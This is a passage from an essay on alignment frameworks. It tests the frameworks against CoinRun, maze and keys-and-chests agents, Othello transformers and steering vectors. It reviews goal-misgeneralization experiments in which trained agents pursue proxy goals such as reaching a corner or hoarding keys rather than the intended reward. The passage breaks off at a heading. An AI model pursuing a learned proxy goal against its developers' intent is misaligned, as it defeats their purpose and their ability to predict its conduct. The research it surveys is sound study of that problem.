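# Shared test objects for rival alignment theories: CoinRun, maze agents, Othello transformers and steering vectors

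## The frameworks, the four test objects and what a shared test can show

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. A training process sets those parameters, so nobody can look in the code to find out what a trained network is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. Researchers have therefore proposed several frameworks, which are sets of assumptions and terms for explaining what trained AI systems learn and how they could go wrong.

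The frameworks disagree, at least in theory. Some researchers worry about networks that search for ways to achieve a single objective. Others expect networks to learn a looser collection of influences, each active in its own kind of situation. Still others see little here beyond the known difficulty networks have with unfamiliar data. Researchers from different frameworks have occasionally studied the same trained network, task or technique, which makes it a shared testbed. Four examples are agents trained on the video game CoinRun, agents trained to solve mazes, networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello, and steering vectors, a technique for altering a network while it runs.

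### The four test objects

The CoinRun and maze agents are trained with reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps the agent's observations to the probabilities of its actions. Here the policy is a neural network. After training, the policy picks actions without using the reward, so the agent can keep doing something that is no longer rewarded.

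CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

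The same group trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese can be anywhere, many mazes contain a decision square, the tile where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* redirected one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters, by changing its activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, so unlike parameters, they change from one input to the next.

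The Othello networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence, keeps a list of activations for each position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a further step transforms each list separately. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next item. Researchers trained such a network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board, and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. This suggests that the network has a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the process that generates its inputs.

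Two tools for reading activations recur in this work. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the state of a board square, from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in the list *x* by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the property as present if the sum *w·x + b* is positive. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance, is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It approximates *x* as *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*s are the directions and the *f*s are the amounts of each, most of them zero for any one input. Researchers then try to work out what a direction stands for by inspecting the inputs on which it is active.

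A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations while it runs, in order to change its behavior. Researchers use a probe only to observe activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so a probe may detect information that the network never uses. If adding a steering vector changes the network's behavior, that is at least evidence about causes.

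### What each framework claims

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the account of learned optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through parameters. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. It only needs to have led to good performance during training, and it may diverge from the intended goal afterwards.

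Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to aim for doors or for red things, and the two aims look identical until the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Their framework allows for both outcomes and has terms for each, but it does not by itself show which is likelier in a given maze.

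The mesa-optimization framework also holds that whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behavior alone cannot settle the question. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, though only the trivial one of doing what bricks do. If an agent runs to the right in every level, we can infer its behavioral objective, but not what its mesa-objective is or whether it has one.

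A consequentialist description presents an agent as choosing actions for their expected effect on one fixed objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the classic argument for describing capable agents this way in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, swaps that for onion, then swaps the onion for mushroom. He has the slice he started with and a penny less, so keeping it would have left him strictly better off. A family of theorems shows more generally that an agent that avoids such losses must behave as if it assigned consistent numerical values, or utilities, to outcomes and weighted them by probabilities. Yudkowsky is explicit that this concerns outward behavior. It does not show that the agent represents utilities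 internally, so a consequentialist description can be right about an agent that is not a mesa-optimizer.

It is less clear whether anything could refute such a description. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* relays the researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximizes the function that gives 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else. The description is testable only if it states an objective in ordinary terms, such as cheese and corners, before anyone looks at the data.

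Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which, according to the overview *Shard Theory*, aims to explain how the reinforcement schedules of learning agents relate to the values they acquire. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts resembling those in which it was reinforced. An agent has several shards, which can pull it toward different plans. A mouse, for example, might have one shard pulling it toward nearby cheese and another pulling it toward the corner. Proponents conclude that one can predict which goals an agent will form from what training rewarded, and which goal will dominate in a given situation from how closely that situation resembles the rewarded ones.

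Shard theory differs only partly from the consequentialist view. Turner accepts that an agent made of shards can weigh the consequences of its actions, but he doubts that such an agent is best modeled as running a crisp search on behalf of one objective that stays fixed across situations. The theory still lacks an agreed definition of a shard in terms of parameters and activations, which makes it hard to say when someone has failed to find one.

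Many machine-learning researchers would classify all of this as out-of-distribution generalization, the long-standing problem of performing well on data unlike the training data. Langosco and colleagues do so, although they also cite Hubinger's work and share its worry about advanced systems. They define goal misgeneralization formally without making any claim about search. A trajectory τ is the record of one run of an agent. Let *p*_agt(τ) be the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would produce τ, averaged over possible reward functions, and let *p*_dev(τ) be the probability that a device following some fixed policy would produce it, averaged over possible policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and *p*_agt(τ) exceeds *p*_dev(τ) on average.

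Langosco and colleagues give an equally modest account of the cause. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a feature that correlates with reward in training but not later. Whether the network learns the proxy depends on what is easier to learn, and they expect proxies to win when they are simpler than the true goal or lead to reward more often. The natural remedy is more varied training data. All of this is compatible with both Hubinger's framework and shard theory, which suggests that these views will be hard to tell apart.

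Mechanistic interpretability instead studies how a network computes what it computes. Sharkey and colleagues describe its central method as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Single neurons make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many in the field have instead adopted the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode many properties as directions in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activations. If the hypothesis is right, it makes sense to look for these properties with simple probes and sparse autoencoders, because both methods find directions.

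Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, works from the top down. Its practitioners start with a concept that people already have, such as honesty, look for the pattern of activations across a whole layer that tracks it, and use that pattern to monitor or change the network's behavior. They rely on directions as much as the mechanistic researchers do, but they require less explanation and will work with a representation before anyone has traced the computation that produces it.

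The frameworks conflict only on some points. A mesa-optimizer and a shard could each store an objective as a direction in activation space, so steering a network by adding a vector provides evidence about directions but does not yet show which theory of goals is true.

### When a result counts between theories

The arithmetic of evidence makes the requirement exact. Let A and B be two theories. After a result, the odds of A against B equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

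P(result given A) / P(result given B)

Suppose A implies an 80% chance of the result and B implies 20%. If the result appears, the ratio is 4, so someone who began at even odds should now favor A by 4 to 1. If it does not appear, the ratio is 20% over 80%, and they should favor B by 4 to 1. If both theories imply 80%, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however striking the result looks to an outsider. A discriminating prediction is one that is stated before the result and for which rival frameworks imply clearly different probabilities.

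The same logic applies to the goals an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze game that rewards an agent for collecting chests, each of which requires a key. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also valued keys for their own sake would behave much like one that valued only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that valued keys would make long detours to collect spare ones. Even a large number of levels of the first kind would be nearly useless for telling the two goals apart, just as an experiment for which all the frameworks predict the same result is nearly useless for telling the frameworks apart.

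Even a prediction that discriminates between theories rarely tests one of them in isolation. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing around 1900, argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments and conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his main example. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and Foucault's experiment supported the wave theory. Duhem replied that the experiment showed that something in the particle theorists' system was wrong, but not which part. They could have kept the particles and changed their assumptions about how water acts on them.

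Such a move is sometimes justified. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics implied, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, postulating a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists.

The maze agent shows how easily the problem arises in alignment research. Peli, who analyzed the mouse's choices with Turner, considered an agent with a fixed value for cheese, a fixed value for the corner and a preference for earlier rewards. He reasoned that its choices should depend on how many steps away the cheese is and hardly at all on the straight-line distance through the walls. If straight-line distance does matter, a defender of the consequentialist description can revise the list of things the agent values. Peli suggests one such revision, in which the mouse gains something on every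 turn for being near the corner and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The defender can also blame the network, which one reader of Peli's analysis thought too weak to tell us much about how smarter agents will decide.

Suppose theory A implies an 80% chance of success only if some auxiliary assumption holds, and otherwise implies 20%, the same as theory B. If the assumption is as likely to be false as true, A implies 50% overall. A success then multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.5 instead of by 4, as it would if the assumption were certain, and a failure multiplies them by 0.625 instead of 0.25. Both results are weaker evidence, but they still help us choose between the theories. Duhem's point seems to imply no more than that, which fits the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that people draw radical conclusions about science from mild, true versions of Duhem's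 point.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, wanted to know when repairs of this kind are respectable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that every research program has a hard core of theses that its members will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. A progressive program also predicts novel facts, which neither its rivals nor common opinion would lead anyone to expect, and some of these predictions turn out true. Halley, for example, used Newton's mechanics to calculate decades ahead when and where a comet would return, and it came back on schedule. In a degenerating program, members explain each surprise after it has happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose defenders had separate explanations for the Budapest rising of 1956 and Prague in 1968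 but had foreseen neither.

Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a fact novel. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, lists three accounts: a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared, if nobody built the theory to fit it, or if no other theory explains it. Not all of them grant that prediction deserves extra credit. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, counts Mill and Keynes among those who denied it.

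Forecasts written down in advance are preferable for testing the frameworks described above, because these are mostly stated in words and can be reinterpreted to fit a result. Once the mouse has run to the corner, it is easy to feel that shard theory, or learned optimization, gave that outcome 80% all along. A written forecast removes that temptation. The doubters are right that timing would not matter if two theories came with fixed probabilities, since the likelihood ratio would be the same whether anyone worked them out before or after the result.

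Each of the four test objects raises three questions. Did the frameworks give different probabilities to the result before anyone knew it? Did the result distinguish between them? Did anyone revise their account afterwards, or did every side consider the result compatible with its existing account?

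## Training experiments on CoinRun and the mazes

In 2019, before goal misgeneralization had its name, Evan Hubinger proposed a maze and Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests as toy environments in which they expected a trained agent to learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues built versions of both, added CoinRun, and published the results as a preprint in 2021 and at the ICML conference in 2022. So people working with the idea of mesa-optimization expected this failure in advance. But most machine-learning researchers would probably also have predicted that the agent would run past the coin, because they already knew that image classifiers often rely on shortcuts, such as the background of a photo.

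### How often the agent misses the coin

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen. The coin's position was already fixed in the original game, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to change the game for training. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

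An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moves right and jumps at random got it in 55.50%. The sampling error on the agent's score is about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also describe a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

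Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy that cannot see the coin would run into it anyway. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than such a policy would. This is the better comparison if the baseline policy survives as well as the real one, since the difference then cannot come from dodging monsters. The result suggests that seeing the coin slightly attracted the agent, so the usual summary that the agent ignores the coin may be too strong.

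Langosco and colleagues tested moving the coin in some training levels as a remedy. Moving it in 2% of them (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often helped further. One reader of the 2021 version estimated from the graph that the first 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose. He guessed that a few moved coins are enough to teach the agent that running right is inadequate, but too few to teach it a good alternative.

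All the frameworks can accommodate this improvement. Moving the coin makes the training data more varied, penalizes a mesa-objective of reaching the end of the level and, in shard theory's terms, reinforces coin-seeking in new contexts.

### The mazes and the keys

In the first maze experiment, an agent trained with the cheese in the exact top-right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 tiles. As the region grew, the agents performed better in tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guarantees the reward once the region has more than one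 tile.

A second maze experiment placed the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random during training so that the agent could not rely on position. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it, so it generalized by color rather than by shape. This was not obviously a mistake, since the training reward fits "yellow things" as well as "lines". Langosco and colleagues likewise say that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

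In the keys and chests game, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays as an inventory in the top-right corner of the screen. Unlike the corner in the maze experiments, keys are a proxy that helps the agent get the reward. They are also easier to get than opened chests, so an agent that values them gets more frequent feedback.

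### The actor and the critic

The wrong goal that the CoinRun agent learned could have been to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. In ordinary levels, both goals lead to the same behavior.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic algorithm, in which the network has two outputs on top of shared layers. The actor is the policy, which picks the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state, and during training the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor picks moves without using the critic's estimates.

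Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, so an actor maximizing this estimate would have stayed there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

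This experiment is a well-designed test between two candidate goals, but it is less useful for comparing frameworks. It counts against one simple picture of learned optimization, in which the policy searches for the states that the network itself rates most highly. Hubinger's framework does not require that picture, since the mesa-objective could be anywhere in the actor, and the actor may have no mesa-objective at all. The experiment also shows that value estimates can be an unreliable guide to an agent's goal, because the actor and the critic learned different things even though they were parts of one network.

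### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by comparing goal-seeking agents with fixed devices, to exclude mere incompetence. In their conference slides, they illustrate incompetence with an agent whose view of CoinRun they corrupt by changing the contrast.

They tested the definition on rule-generated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One path led efficiently to the goal's former location. It was about 8 million times as probable under the mixture of goal-seeking agents as under the mixture of devices, so the definition correctly classified it as goal-directed. Another path wandered at random until it reached a memorized route, and the method gave it only a 6.7% chance of coming from an agent.

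Langosco and colleagues did not run this calculation on CoinRun, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. Setting aside cases where the agent can't see the coin, the result would depend heavily on which devices one considers likely beforehand. Someone who gave a high prior probability to short fixed rules, such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way", could conclude that the CoinRun agent is a device, in which case its failure would not be goal misgeneralization.

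*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that needs neither reinforcement learning nor a prior over rewards. It calls a model capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make the model perform it well there. The model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as already performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The paper states explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally.

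Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization differs from Langosco and colleagues' mainly in requiring that the model be capable of what its designers intended. Suppose an agent runs skillfully to the end of every level but would have to learn coin-collecting almost from scratch. Langosco and colleagues' definition would include it, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The CoinRun agent probably meets the stricter definition, since Armstrong and colleagues later got an agent to collect noticeably more coins with 100,000 further time steps, a two-thousandth of the original training.

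The wider definition also covers language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. In one of their grid games, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Its behavior lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, so no single, clear wrong goal described it. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

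### Three readings of the same agents

When the CoinRun group first announced its results, it presented them to alignment researchers as evidence about inner alignment, the problem of getting a network to pursue the objective it was trained on. The group noted that the field then had two main definitions of the term. Under the first, an agent is inner-misaligned if it is a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective differs from the training objective. Under the second, an agent is inner-misaligned if its behavior becomes unacceptable in new situations, whatever goes on inside it. The CoinRun agent clearly meets the second definition but may not meet the first, because nobody had shown that it performs any internal search, as a mesa-optimizer would.

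In the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. They add that the two might become equivalent under a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization. People who cite CoinRun as proof that networks develop inner objectives are therefore claiming more than the experimenters did.

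A machine-learning researcher can describe the same agents without mentioning goals. Training did not show whether the coin or its location caused the reward, so many functions fitted the data equally well. Which one the network learned depended on its inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a network and its training algorithm favor some of these functions over others. Langosco and colleagues accept this description but keep the language of goals because a competent agent with the wrong objective can do more damage than a confused one. That is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of agent, but it does not help us predict which function a network will learn.

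Turner interprets the maze agents as having several shards. His argument relies on one network, which Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese placed randomly in the top-right 5×5 region.

### The argument from the 5×5 maze

Turner argues against the view that training selects policies for maximizing reward and inductive biases only break ties. On that view, he says, an agent trained with the cheese always in the exact corner might well learn "go to the corner", since that earns as much reward as "go to the cheese". But with the 5×5 region, the two are no longer tied, because a mouse that goes to the corner and stops will often miss the cheese. If reward took priority, training should have produced a mouse that always goes for the cheese.

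When the cheese is not in the corner, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In one maze it comes within three tiles of the cheese and still goes to the corner. Turner concludes that the network learned multiple goals that activate more strongly in different situations, and that not all of these goals maximize reward individually. He takes this as evidence for shard theory.

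One reader replied, "Does anyone do this?" He argued that inductive biases obviously do more than break ties. If reward came first and they only broke ties, a network that memorized its training data would nearly always win, and he had never seen anyone predict that.

I think the reply is right about the extreme view, but Langosco and colleagues seem to have held a weaker version of what Turner criticizes. They were surprised that agents still used location as a proxy after it had stopped being a perfect one, so they must have expected, at least loosely, that an imperfect proxy would lose out to the true goal. Turner can fairly point out that this expectation was wrong.

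The positive half of his argument is weaker. Turner's group also counted how often the mouse found the cheese at different distances from the corner, and it always found it inside the 5×5 region. So the policy as a whole did maximize reward on the kind of maze it trained on. A policy of going to the corner region and then to any cheese nearby is compatible with training, and it would miss cheese in other parts of the maze. One can call this two shards or one goal with two steps. Telling these apart requires knowing how the mouse weighs the cheese against the corner in mazes where both attract it, which later statistical work on its choices examined.

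Langosco and colleagues published the curve for regions of different sizes in 2022, before Turner's group analyzed the 5×5 network in 2023. Readers of the 2022 paper already knew that such agents fall somewhere between seeking the corner and seeking the cheese, so shard theory's natural explanation of this mixture does not count as a discriminating prediction.

### Armstrong's two reward hypotheses

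Several groups have since tried to fix these agents, each based on an idea of what went wrong. Armstrong and colleagues, who worked with the company Aligned AI, argue that the training data fit more than one reward function and the agent learns the simplest. Their algorithm, ACE, therefore looks for several reward functions that fit the data.

The agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun. Then, without receiving any reward, it explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly heading right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. By comparing these with images from training, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then trained to maximize the average of the two. For another agent, a person gave a single bit of feedback by looking at one typical image for each candidate and picking the correct one,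 and the agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unlabeled images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Unlabeled images and one bit from a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement on the standard agent. They get this figure by subtracting the random mover's score from both, which leaves 16.20 points against 3.63. The difference between the two agents is 12.57 points, and the best agent still fails to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It is hard to know how much of that remaining failure is due to the agent's goals. An agent trained on the moved-coin levels with the true reward would have been a useful comparison,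 because it would show how many coins this kind of agent can reach when it has the right goal.

These percentages are not comparable with Langosco and colleagues' curves, because Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline and counted every missed coin, even when the agent missed it because it died. Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check which part of it produces its results.

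The experiment is still informative as a test of the underlying idea. An algorithm could separate the coin from the end of the level using unlabeled images of the new levels, so the evidence needed to learn the right goal was available. However, the agents learned from a reward function that ACE had constructed outside the policy, so their success provides little evidence about what goal, or how many goals, the original policy had.

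### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, left the misgeneralizing agent unchanged but let it ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, which chose the next move whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the average reward at equal rates of asking, because an agent that always asked would act exactly as the expert did.

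They first measured uncertainty from the probabilities the agent gave its possible moves. All five versions of this did better than no help, but the agent mostly asked for help when it had already reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. They then tried a detector of unusual observations, applied either to the raw image or to the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both versions did better than the first five. The much simpler method of asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did as well as the detectors and also clearly beat the first five.

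To test whether any method could have done better, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. Both far outperformed everything else. The controller that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the first agent's activations called more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

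That would be a strong result, but the evidence for it is indirect. The controller learned by trial and error, and it may have settled on ledges because they worked well enough, even if some information about the coin was available to it. A direct test would be to train probes to detect the coin from the activations, including those at earlier layers. There is also some evidence against the result. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' study missed visible coins a little less often than agents blind to the coin would have, and earlier interpretability work by Jacob Hilton and others had found a feature in a CoinRun network that seemed to detect coins.

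If the network has no representation of the coin, it is wrong to say that it knows about the coin but pursues something else. The case looks more like an ordinary failure to learn a feature that training never made useful. Whether it meets Shah and colleagues' definition would then depend on how quickly tuning could supply the missing feature. This reasoning may not apply to the 5×5 maze agent, which did need to find the cheese within the corner region during training.

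### Choosing the levels that expose the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how the mix of training levels can let an agent learn a proxy goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can produce this agent. The paper's first theorem generalizes this example, showing that the proxy can survive whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the gap from the best score that training tolerates.

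The proposed alternative minimizes regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best achievable score in the same level:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the policy and *V* is the policy's expected score under the true goal. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, so it would choose only levels that expose the proxy, and the same agent's loss could rise from 0.01 to 1. The second theorem is that, in the idealized setting, a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, because some policy has zero regret in every level.

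The first theorem also gives a more reasonable version of the selection view that Turner attacks. In this version, reward rules out only the policies that fall outside some tolerance, and inductive biases can favor an imperfect proxy among those that remain. The theorem does not predict which policy will emerge, because it proves only that misgeneralization is possible and does not model inductive bias.

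The experiments used simplified remakes of Langosco and colleagues' games, on 15-by-15 grids with the cheese in the top-left corner. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With ordinary training, agents reliably went for the cheese only when that share reached about 10%, and the keys-and-chests game gave the same result. In a third game, where a dish usually marked the cheese, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner maze. The strongest method used the exact best score for each level and could edit levels to make similar ones. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

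The best possible score is usually unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it. On the keys-and-chests task, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used the estimator that needs no special knowledge. Agents rarely achieved a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the algorithm underestimated the best possible score there and how far the agent fell short of it. The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

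The 10% needed here and the 2% that greatly helped in CoinRun come from experiments with different games, network inputs and measures, so comparing them shows only that there is no universal threshold. The remedy assumes a trustworthy reward in exactly the levels that distinguish the goals, which Armstrong and colleagues had set out to do without. The two methods address different problems, so ranking them by score would be meaningless.

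### Predicting goals from training history

In the most recent work on maze agents, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the agents' goals. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them again on another object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pairing.

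If each object gets a single score for each agent, the scores predict which object the agent will choose more often in about 90% of pairings that were not used to fit them. Features rewarded in the first round of training also kept some of their value to the agents after the second round, even when the second round did not involve those features.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In an invented example, this level is 4 and all feature values rise at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the same agent is then trained on a red diamond, red already contributes 2, so the remaining 2 are split equally, raising red to 3 and diamond to 1. The agent now values the red diamond at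 4 and the red cross at 5, so it prefers its old goal to the new one. An agent trained only on the red diamond would have given diamond a value of 2. In the real agents, too, shared features grew stronger and limited the learning of new ones.

The full model also allows for the network learning some features faster than others and confusing some with each other. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is much closer to a forecast than anything in the argument over the 5×5 maze. But a version that ignored the order of the two rounds did nearly as well, so the model does not yet capture the effect of training history very precisely.

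The finding that past reinforcement shapes present goals fits shard theory, although Brown and Young took their inspiration from theories of associative learning in psychology. The finding that one score per object explains so many of the agent's preferences fits the consequentialist description. The results don't favor either side much, because each preference is an average over 100 mazes, with the objects at different distances from the agent. Shard theory, unlike a fixed set of values, predicts that the immediate situation affects preferences, but the averaging hides any such effect.

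One of Brown and Young's findings directly conflicts with the earlier results. Their agents generally followed shape more than color, while Langosco and colleagues' agent followed color 89% of the time. The number of pixels per tile may explain the difference. The earlier mazes were up to 25 tiles across in an image 64 pixels wide, so the largest had fewer than 3 pixels per tile, and at that size a gem and a line look much alike. Brown and Young's mazes were 8 tiles across in a 128-pixel image, which gives about 16 pixels per tile. If so, the goal the agent learned in the second maze experiment depended largely on image resolution.

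## Statistics of the maze agent's choices

Turner's group recorded thousands of choices that the mouse from the 5×5 experiment made at decision squares, and looked for features of the maze that predicted them. They were most interested in the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, because they thought it could distinguish shard theory from a consequentialist description.

### Steps and straight lines

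Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent takes to reach them. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at *C* and the corner at *K*, and they are *n* and *m* steps away. If it maximizes discounted value, it should go for the cheese when

γⁿ*C* > γᵐ*K*

Straight-line distance does not appear in this condition. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two tiles, and cheese just behind a wall may be 2 tiles away in a straight line but 30 steps away along the path. A discounting mouse should treat it like any other cheese 30 steps away. A mouse that valued only cheese would have no trade-off to make. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that the optimal policy in its own version of the game follows a shortest path to the cheese.

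Turner's group started from shard theory and reasoned differently. During training, nearly all the moves that clearly led toward cheese were made when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. If a cheese shard is more active in situations that resemble those, cheese that looks close on the screen should attract the mouse more, even when the path to it is long. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, testing this was the one behavioral experiment that Turner proposed before the project began. That makes it close to a discriminating prediction, at least against the simple discounting mouse, although the group made it privately and outsiders have to take their word for the timing.

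### The first regression

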